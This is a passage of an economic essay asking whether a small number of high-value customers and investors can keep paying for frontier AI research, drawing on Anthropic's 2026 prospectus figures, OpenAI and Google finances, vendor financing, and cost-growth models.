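This makes the newest cases poor evidence about AI. TSMC's 2-nanometre fabs are an example of a few customers funding very expensive technology, but much of the money came from AI spending. Using the fabs as evidence that AI companies will be able to pay for their next models is therefore circular. If investors lost confidence in AI, the fabs and the models would run short of money at the same time.

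Part of what ASML earns from the AI boom now goes back into AI research. In 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, for about 11% of the company.

The deposits that memory makers have collected are the clearest case of this overlap, because AI and cloud companies paid most of them. TSMC's newest nodes overlap only partly, because Apple and other makers of ordinary electronics still buy a large share of the chips. The early integrated circuits, the development of EUV up to 2019 and TSMC's nodes built mainly for phones came before the AI boom, so they count as separate evidence. Of these, only the early integrated circuits had few uses as well as few customers.

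## Who pays for frontier AI research now?

In 2026, Anthropic's customers have covered nearly all of its costs, including research. OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs in the latest quarter, and investors paid the rest. Google funds its frontier AI research mainly with profits from advertising.

Anthropic has published the most detail because it went public in November. Before going public, a US company must publish a prospectus describing its accounts, its risks and any heavy dependence on a few customers. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and added third-quarter figures in an amendment a week later.

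### Anthropic's income and costs

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $693 million | $567 million |

The revenue and loss figures are from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which quotes the amended prospectus. The computing costs are from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

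Operating costs include computing, salaries, sales and the shares that Anthropic gives its employees. They exclude a much larger paper loss of $94 billion. Investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and the notes gained value because the company did. This cost Anthropic no cash, but it accounted for most of the company's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months.

The amount spent on research is harder to determine. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Those amounts add up to $12.1 billion, but Anthropic's entire computing bill for those months was $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. If nearly all of the $2.4 billion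 was for computing, Anthropic spent at most about $6.5 billion on computing for research.

Anthropic's research budget of $9.7 billion is 60% of its first-half revenue. ASML spends about 14% of its revenue on research and TSMC 6.5%, so Anthropic's customers pay far more towards the next generation of the product, per dollar spent, than buyers of chips or chipmaking machines.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing it bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones. Only part of that $5.0 billion was extra cost. If short-term computing was 50% more expensive, for example, the premium was about $1.7 billion, which is still three times the loss.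 Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge and the cost of paying employees in shares, it would have made a profit of $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so customers covered only about a third of its costs. In the first nine months of 2026 they covered 96%. Investors have given Anthropic far more than it has used. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

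### How many customers provide the money

Two customers each provided about 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $550 million, according to 程's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). The prospectus doesn't name them. Some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both sell AI tools to programmers.

No customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%. The top five's share fell to 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half if they were the same five companies. TSMC depends much more heavily on its largest customers, since its top ten provided 78% of its revenue in 2025.

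Below the top five, Anthropic has a long list of customers. In the twelve months to September 2026:

- More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each. They paid $26.1 billion in total, or 74% of revenue.
- About 1,900 of those spent more than $1 million, and about 250 spent more than $10 million.
- Some 40 million smaller customers paid the other 26%, an average of about $230 each.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of what the very largest customers pay. About 10,000 customers spent between $100,000 and $1 million, so they can't have spent more than $10 billion between them. The 1,900 above them must have paid at least $16 billion, or 46% of revenue. Suppose the 10,000 spent $300,000 each on average, and the 1,650 customers between $1 million and $10 million spent $3 million each. The top 250 then paid

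$26.1 billion − $3.0 billion − $5.0 billion ≈ $18 billion

or about half of Anthropic's revenue. The averages are guesses, and slightly higher ones would bring the top 250 down to about 45%.

This is fairly good evidence against the premise that only wide adoption can bring in enough revenue. The United States alone has about six million businesses with employees, and 11,900 is one in 500 of them. A few hundred companies may be paying for half of everything Anthropic does. Ball thought nobody would build a data centre to serve 100 companies, which is not far from that number. However, he was describing what investors expect in the future, and Anthropic's investors certainly expect more customers than this.

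Much of the growth also came from Anthropic's existing customers. By September, those who had been buying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year, so these customers probably provided around three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue, depending on how Anthropic calculates the ninefold increase. They were mostly using AI more heavily, which can happen much faster than AI spreads to new companies.

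### What the customers do with it

Writing software is probably the largest use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic was early to sell an AI system that edits and tests code by itself, and the two companies that investors guessed were its top customers in 2025 both sell coding tools. But Anthropic does not seem to have published a breakdown of revenue by use. Sacra reports only that 79% of revenue in the first nine months came from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions.

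The number of other uses is growing. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude, Anthropic's AI model, available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC is building it into work for clients. Customers also use it for accounting, legal documents and financial analysis. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue, or around $2 billion in nine months.

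If coding dominates, Anthropic has thousands of large customers but a fairly narrow set of uses, like the glassmaker that sold only to observatories. The comparison is limited because companies in every industry pay for software. A bank that uses Claude to rewrite its payment system pays with money from its account holders, most of whom may never use AI themselves, so its demand for AI depends on their existing demand for banking. Companies that buy software also spend heavily on programmers already, so they can pay for AI out of that large budget before any new market develops.

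### Who has promised to pay whom

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future purchases by the end of June and $13.8 billion by the end of September. The September total is less than two and a half months of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Anthropic has promised its own suppliers $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Sacra gives the dates:

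| When Anthropic must pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| In the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Later, but before 2031 | $377.7 billion |
| Almost entirely between 2031 and 2045 | $447.9 billion |

The total is 65 times what customers have promised Anthropic, but that ratio exaggerates the danger because many of the payments are more than four years away. The payments due within a year, shown in the first row, are more informative. They come to $69.8 billion, and Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion over that year if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level. That would leave nothing for salaries and other costs, so Anthropic must either keep growing or draw on its savings.

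Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79 billion of that went to the company, before fees, and the rest to existing shareholders. These savings and the sale proceeds would together cover three years of payments at the first year's level. But the payments will grow, and Ortutay warns in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026) that the company will probably run through its cash quickly if it can't keep raising more.

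In 2012, ASML's three largest customers accepted much firmer terms, pledging to fund research for five years. AI customers have little reason to do the same. Michael Levine, finance chief of the software company Fireblocks, said "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," because another developer could suddenly move ahead, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Chipmakers could buy EUV machines only from ASML, while many AI customers use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them. Spellbook, which sells contract review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

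To get firmer commitments, Anthropic offers large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they can't cancel. The rise from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion in three months suggests that some are accepting, but revenue grew faster.

Long-term commitments are common elsewhere in the AI industry. Memory makers have five-year contracts with cloud and AI companies. The cloud company Oracle has $248 billion of data-centre leases that run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers often sign for five, according to Fortune (2026). Each company has longer commitments to its suppliers than from its customers, and the businesses that use the AI have committed least. If those businesses spend less than expected, the developers, cloud companies and their investors will take most of the loss.

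The lack of advance commitments may matter less if customers keep coming back. ASML also paid for most of EUV's development from ordinary orders that customers hadn't pledged years earlier. But ASML had decades of experience with those customers, while Anthropic has a much shorter record with its own and earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Nobody knows how Anthropic's customers would behave in a recession or after a rival released a much better model.

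Competition has already lowered prices. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but this was only about 4% of third-quarter revenue, and heavier use more than made up for it. So far, buyers have been willing to pay well above the cost of serving them, although *Up the Stack*, by Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, predicts that competition will eventually push prices down towards that cost.

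### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). OpenAI's costs for the quarter were therefore at least $23.5 billion.

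| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $17.5 billion | At least $23.5 billion |
| Share of costs covered by revenue | 97% | At most 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a cloud company sells Claude, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The revenue gap is therefore smaller than it looks, but the losses are unaffected because the method changes revenue and costs by the same amount.

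OpenAI's shareholders paid for more than half of its spending, in cash or by giving employees equity. That spending includes research and the cost of serving a very large number of free users.

OpenAI started with a much broader group of customers than Anthropic, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provide more than half of the company's revenue, and that its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter. If those sales doubled to just over $5 billion, they were about $2.5 billion in the second quarter, or 37% of revenue, and the consumer share fell from about 63% to just under half in three months.

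Consumers still pay OpenAI almost $5 billion a quarter, but that is less than $5 for each weekly user. A much smaller number of businesses already provides more of OpenAI's revenue than consumers do. Advertising adds little so far. In August, OpenAI said its advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). People adopted ChatGPT very quickly, but it was widely used for several years before OpenAI came close to covering its costs.

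Google can afford to wait longer for AI revenue. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024 after spending $49 billion on research of all kinds, and about three-quarters of its revenue came from advertising. Using that income to fund AI research is the closest match to how ASML paid for EUV. Advertisers pay to reach people who search the web and watch videos, so Google's AI research depends on very broad demand for other products.

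In June, even Google announced plans to raise $80 billion in outside money for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Most of that will probably pay for data centres that serve customers as well as researchers, so the figure doesn't measure research costs.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In 2012 chipmakers bought shares in their supplier, ASML, but in AI, suppliers often invest in their customers. Cloud companies and chip designers invest in AI developers, which then buy computing from them. Vendor financing is an arrangement in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products.

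Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the company's chips. Those chips cost $4 billion to make. The chip company gets its $10 billion back as revenue, so it has in effect exchanged $4 billion of manufacturing for shares in the developer. If the developer goes bankrupt, the chip company has lost $4 billion. But if chips are scarce, it could have sold the same ones to another buyer for $10 billion, so the investment costs it the full $10 billion.

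Several of Anthropic's suppliers have made deals of this kind:

| Company | Money for Anthropic | What Anthropic buys | Resells Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8.0 billion invested from 2023 to 2025, an option to invest $5.0 billion more, and up to $15 billion in financing | More than $100 billion of computing | Yes |
| Google | Investments, and up to $20 billion in financing | About $121 billion of cloud computing, plus leased chips | Yes |
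| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion of computing, announced at the same time | Yes |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | Chips, mostly through cloud companies | No |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in financing | Chips that it designs with Google | No |

The financing amounts come from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Amazon's credit facility shows the connection between financing and computing capacity most clearly. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic can borrow more as Amazon delivers capacity. The money therefore becomes available at about the time Anthropic needs to pay for that capacity.

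OpenAI has similar relationships with Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft sells it computing and owned about 27% of the company by the end of 2025. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude through their clouds, use it themselves and compete with it. When a company buys Claude from Amazon, Amazon keeps part of the payment, and Anthropic may spend part of the rest on Amazon's computers. Anthropic warns that these suppliers could put their own AI products first when computing capacity is short, or learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders.

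As users of Claude, these investors do resemble Intel in 2012, because they benefit if Anthropic's research succeeds. Salesforce, a simpler example, builds Claude into its business software and owns a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion. Strategic partners also get little control, as at ASML. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a class of shares held mainly by "strategic business partners" has almost no voting rights.

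Suppliers' investments have been very profitable on paper. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That is about six times the $8.0 billion it had invested by the end of 2025. Intel, TSMC and Samsung had a smaller paper gain of 60% on their ASML shares within eighteen months.

Vendor financing makes outside demand harder to judge. If Nvidia invests in a developer that then buys Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise even though no bank or software company has bought anything. Suppliers also differ in where their money comes from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can invest profits from shopping, advertising and office software, which come from hundreds of millions of people. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI spending, so its investments partly give the AI industry its own money back.

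Suppliers are probably not Anthropic's main source of funds, however. Broadcom, Google and Amazon could provide $77 billion in financing, about 9% of Anthropic's computing commitments. Anthropic's two large funding rounds in 2026 raised $95 billion. Investment firms led both, and Singapore's state investment fund, GIC, co-led the first. Some suppliers may have contributed to those rounds, but pension savers, state funds and other shareholders now carry much of the risk.

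### Governments as customers

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's contract was for two years, but even if the department had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been less than 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. By comparison, the government bought 72% of American integrated circuits in 1965 and about 10% in 1978.

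These contracts don't cover all government spending on AI. Intelligence agencies may have secret contracts, and the military also gets AI through cloud companies and contractors such as Palantir. Even if the true amount were ten times as high, the government would provide only about 6% of Anthropic's revenue.

The government also doesn't pay a premium for AI as it did for early semiconductors. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their products for $1 for a year, which meant the suppliers were subsidising the government. They presumably hoped that officials would get used to the products and pay the normal price later.

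Anthropic then disagreed with its military customer, the Pentagon, over how Claude could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related one.

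If Fairchild or Texas Instruments had lost the government as a customer in 1963, it would have lost nearly all its sales of integrated circuits. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, rose 144% in the quarter after the dispute. The supply-chain label threatened Anthropic more than the lost contract did, because it could have forced defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work, and some might have found it simpler to stop using it altogether.

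## Could a few high-value buyers keep up with AI research costs?

AI research costs have been growing two- to fourfold every year. At that rate, even buyers willing to put up to $1 trillion a year into one company's research would reach that limit in about three to six years. If AI research costs grew as slowly as chip research costs did, the same buyers could keep paying for decades.

### How fast the costs are growing

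Some estimates cover only the training run that produces a finished model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates this cost for the most compute-intensive models since 2016, including chips, energy, cloud rental and staff. Each model's chip cost covers only the share of the chips' working life that it used. The estimated cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9.

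Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, now shows frontier training costs growing 3.5 times a year. Its other figures are consistent with this. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year. Together, these imply that training costs grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

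In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses the same group's database and finds slower growth. By July 2026, the most expensive known training run had cost about ten times as much, adjusted for inflation, as the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in March 2023. The highest cost had therefore only roughly doubled each year. Developers publish little about their newest models, so the database may be missing some of the most expensive runs.

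A single training run is also a small part of total research spending. Anthropic's research budget for the first half of 2026 was $9.7 billion, or $19.4 billion at an annual rate, and a $500 million run would take less than 3% of the annual figure.

Company accounts also cover the rest of the research, but they usually combine computing for research with computing for serving customers. Epoch AI found enough data to separate the two only for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on total computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

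| Source | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Poleg | Most expensive known training run, 2023–2026, after inflation | About 2 times |
| Cottier and colleagues | Training runs of the most compute-intensive models since 2016 | 2.4 times |
| Epoch AI | Frontier training runs | 3.5 times |
| Josh You | All computing at OpenAI | 3 times |
| Josh You | All computing at Anthropic | 4 times |

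EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) also gives the figure for the first half of 2025, $2.3 billion, which implies 3.8-fold growth in a year. All of these numbers are far above the 7% a year at which chip research effort grew, though none is exactly the frontier research cost.

### When would the money run out?

Suppose research costs *C* this year and grows by a factor *g* each year, and a group of buyers can pay at most *W* a year towards it. After *t* years the cost is *C* × *g*^*t*, so it reaches the buyers' limit when

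*t* = ln(*W* ÷ *C*) ÷ ln(*g*)

With *C* at $19.4 billion and *W* at $1 trillion, costs would reach the limit in 4.3 years if they grow 2.5-fold a year, and in 58 years if they grow 7% a year.

A few totals help to judge what *W* might be. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, who earn an average of about $145,000 a year, or $250 billion altogether. The world may have 30 million developers. If their average pay is $35,000, which is a guess, they earn about $1 trillion a year. The world spends roughly $3 trillion a year on research and development of every kind, including work in companies, universities and governments.

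| Growth in research cost | *W* = $250 billion | *W* = $1 trillion | *W* = $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 38 years | 58 years | 75 years |
| 1.7 times a year | 4.8 years | 7.4 years | 9.5 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 2.8 years | 4.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 4 times a year | 1.8 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |

How long buyers could keep up with research costs depends much more on how fast those costs grow than on the size of *W*. If costs multiply by 2.5 each year, buyers who could pay ten times as much would keep up with them for only two and a half years longer.

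Even $250 billion is a generous limit for one developer. Employers won't spend their entire software payroll on AI unless it replaces nearly all of their programmers or earns them a lot more money. Several developers are competing for these budgets too. If four of them each spent $19.4 billion on research and that spending grew 2.5 times a year, they would reach the shared limit a year and a half sooner than one developer would alone. Developers also spend some of their revenue on serving customers. Anthropic spent 60% of its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. At that share, a $1 trillion research budget would require about $1.7 trillion in sales.

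Anthropic's 250 largest customers probably paid it about $72 million each in the past year. To provide $1 trillion between them, they would have to pay $4 billion each. The 500 largest companies in the world make an average profit of about $6 billion, so few companies could afford this unless AI brought them a lot of new income. Most of that income would have to come from their own customers, so the funding would still depend on how widely people use what AI helps to make.

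The supply of chips may slow the growth in costs before costs reach any of these limits. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Since each dollar buys 49% more performance each year, spending on those chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). Frontier developers can increase their spending faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing goes to other users. Once they have most of the supply, their spending can't keep growing fourfold a year unless chip production speeds up or prices rise. Epoch AI points out that the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so much faster production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

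If costs grew 1.7-fold a year, $1 trillion would last about seven years, which is longer than four but far short of 58. Buyers' success in paying for chip research is therefore very weak evidence about whether they can pay for AI research at its current rate of growth.

### What if buyers keep paying more?

The calculation treats *W* as fixed, but a better model may be worth more to the same customer. A company that pays $1 million for a tool that helps its programmers might pay $10 million for one that finishes whole projects. If the most that buyers will pay grows by a factor *h* each year, the formula becomes

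*t* = ln(*W* ÷ *C*) ÷ (ln(*g*) − ln(*h*))

With the same $1 trillion starting point and costs that grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, the limit arrives after 7.7 years instead of 4.3 if *h* is 1.5, and after almost 18 years if *h* is 2. If buyers' willingness to pay grows as fast as costs, costs never reach the limit.

So far, revenue has kept up with computing costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The two companies' computing bills grew three- or fourfold a year. This is the best argument that a few high-value buyers could keep up with research costs, because Anthropic earned most of its revenue from a small fraction of businesses.

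If revenue of $105 billion kept quadrupling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about five years. Revenue growth has to slow well before then, and cost growth would have to slow with it. There were early signs of strain in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue rose 47% but its computing bill rose 77%. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that computing took 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. Much of the increase came from expensive short-term contracts, so one bad quarter doesn't prove that costs will keep growing faster than revenue.

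Falling prices help buyers less than one might expect. A model of a given ability gets cheaper to train and run every year as chips and software improve, but developers have spent the savings on more computing because the next model has to be better. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in the use of AI, where the cost of each unit of computing is falling sharply but total spending still climbs because usage is growing even faster. Cheaper computing would matter more if budgets stopped growing, because researchers could still do more each year with the same money.

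### Does AI make its own research cheaper?

If AI systems do part of the research, developers might make more progress per dollar. The best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, training compute and headcount.

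METR estimated progress from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

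METR didn't measure costs, but its estimate has a consequence for them. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, an improvement that used to take a year now takes a little over six months. Over those months, a budget that grows fourfold a year only doubles:

4^(1 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 2.1

Each step in capability therefore multiplies the research budget by about 2.1 instead of 4. Spending would grow as fast as before, so the buyers would reach their limit on the same date, but they would have paid for almost twice as much progress by then. They would gain time only if Anthropic returned to its old pace of progress and saved the difference, which would make $1 trillion last 5.4 years instead of 2.8.

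Anthropic is unlikely to do that. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. AI assistance also costs money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

The speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. At 1.4, each step would multiply the budget by 2.7. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, which may make them easier to improve on than the work customers want done. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

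It is also unclear how far the acceleration can go. Research needs experiments as well as code, and experiments need computing power. Readers discussing an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa considered a researcher who spends half their time coding and can't speed up the other half. Even instant coding would only double that researcher's output. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the acceleration would have to last much longer to change the calculation greatly.

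### Customers with somewhere else to go

AI companies can also lose customers who can easily afford their prices, because those customers, unlike ASML's, can switch to a competitor. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported that frequent outages at Anthropic were pushing some business customers to its competitors.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only a short time. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity skills of the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. The gap may be longer for other skills, but a developer with a lead of six or seven months has little time to recover its costs.

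Suppose a model costs $10 billion to research and earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. Without competition, the developer recovers the research cost in 10 months. If a cheap rival appears after 6.5 months and halves those earnings, the developer needs another 7 months to recover the remaining $3.5 billion, or 13.5 months in total. By then it also has to pay for the next model, which probably costs at least twice as much. By contrast, ASML has sold EUV machines for mass production since 2019 and still has no competitor.

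In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) also expects fierce competition from open models to keep prices below what AI is worth to customers. A bank that would save $50 million with a frontier model might refuse to pay more than $5 million for it if a free model would save $45 million.

Large customers may be harder to lure away than benchmark scores suggest. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months but argues that switching stays difficult for longer. It says open models lack the integration and support that keep customers who spend over $1 million a year. That is plausible for a company that has built Claude into its internal systems, but less so for one that sends each request to the cheapest model.

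Some companies have also begun to question whether they are getting their money's worth. Axios reported in June that 40% of the nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consulting firm Bain had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

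The complaints had little visible effect on total sales in the following months, since Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter. But to keep up with research costs, customers would have to multiply their spending every year, and a finance chief who is already surprised by the bill may not agree to that.

### What would happen if the money fell short?

When chip projects ran short of money or customers, progress rarely stopped completely. More often, the technology arrived late, some companies gave up, or several companies shared the cost.

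A delay seems the most likely result for AI as well. If training budgets stopped growing, better chips would still let developers use about 49% more computing each year. The fivefold increase that now takes one year would take about four. Better algorithms and AI's help with research would add to the progress from better chips. EUV arrived thirteen years later than Intel had forecast in 2001, but mostly because of technical problems, so its delay is only a loose guide to what a shortage of money would do.

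A cash shortage could slow AI research faster than it slowed chip development. A half-finished fab has few other uses, so its owner has a reason to finish it. An AI developer can use the same computers for research or for customers. If it needs cash and has customers waiting, it can move computers out of research within weeks. In April, Axios reported that the industry couldn't buy enough computing to meet demand, so customers would probably have used those computers. Moving them makes the company less likely to fail but delays its next model.

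Companies would also drop out. Each exit would leave more customers for the remaining developers, as it did in the chip industry, but the added revenue would keep up with rising costs for much less time. If half of the developers left and the others took over their customers, each could afford twice the research budget. That would cover an extra ten years of cost growth at 7% a year, but only an extra nine months if costs grew 2.5 times a year. With fewer competitors, the remaining developers could also charge more, but open models would limit how much.

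Pooled funding would also help only briefly. If research costs grow 2.5 times a year, four developers that combined equal research budgets would cover about eighteen months of growth. They would find it harder to agree than the chipmakers in EUV LLC did, because they would be sharing the product they sell, and competition authorities might object. They could more easily share the cost of chips, data centres or safety testing. Governments could also pay, as Japan's does for Rapidus, although so far they have been minor customers for AI.

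An industry can abandon a particular method completely. The chip industry never returned to 450 mm wafers, and AI developers might likewise give up on a very large training run if smaller models with better algorithms sold just as well. Customers would keep buying the models that already worked.

### Could investors cover the gap?

Investors have been willing to pay well ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of loans for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. A separate company borrowed about $35 billion of this, bought Google's AI chips with it and leased them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stopped paying.

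Lenders charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support and 5.75% on the largest part of the rest. Paying 8.5% instead of 5.75% on the full $35 billion would add about $1 billion a year in interest, which Anthropic could easily afford at its present size. It is less clear whether anyone would have lent it that much without Broadcom's guarantee. In October, Broadcom agreed to cover losses on a further $63 billion deal.

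Epoch AI concluded in August that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing. But an article in The Information, which accompanied a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing, calls capital the main bottleneck. Both may be right about different companies. A leading developer with fast-growing sales and a supplier's guarantee can borrow on terms that a smaller cloud company can't get.

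Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which supply AI computing, fell more than 30% in October as investors compared spending on infrastructure with revenue, according to EconoTimes. The fall made investors more selective, but they still invested in the strongest companies. In November, they bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares.

The largest technology companies are less able to help than they were. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter. They can still borrow or sell shares, but they can no longer fund much faster growth in spending from profits alone. Suppliers' guarantees have a similar weakness, because a collapse in AI spending would hurt Broadcom's sales just when lenders asked it to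 pay.

Even willing investors would soon face very large sums. Suppose customers pay for all of a $19.4 billion research budget this year. The budget then grows 2.5 times a year, while customers' payments towards it grow 1.5 times a year:

| | Research budget | Paid by customers | Gap for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | $49 billion | $29 billion | $19 billion |
| Year two | $121 billion | $44 billion | $78 billion |
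| Year three | $303 billion | $65 billion | $238 billion |

Anthropic's savings and the money from its share sale total about $211 billion, which would cover the gap for the first two years if the company needed it for nothing else. It would run out in the third year, when the gap alone would be almost three times the largest initial public offering on record. Investors might still pay if they expected sales to catch up soon afterwards, but they would need to be very sure, because the gap in the fourth year would be $660 billion.
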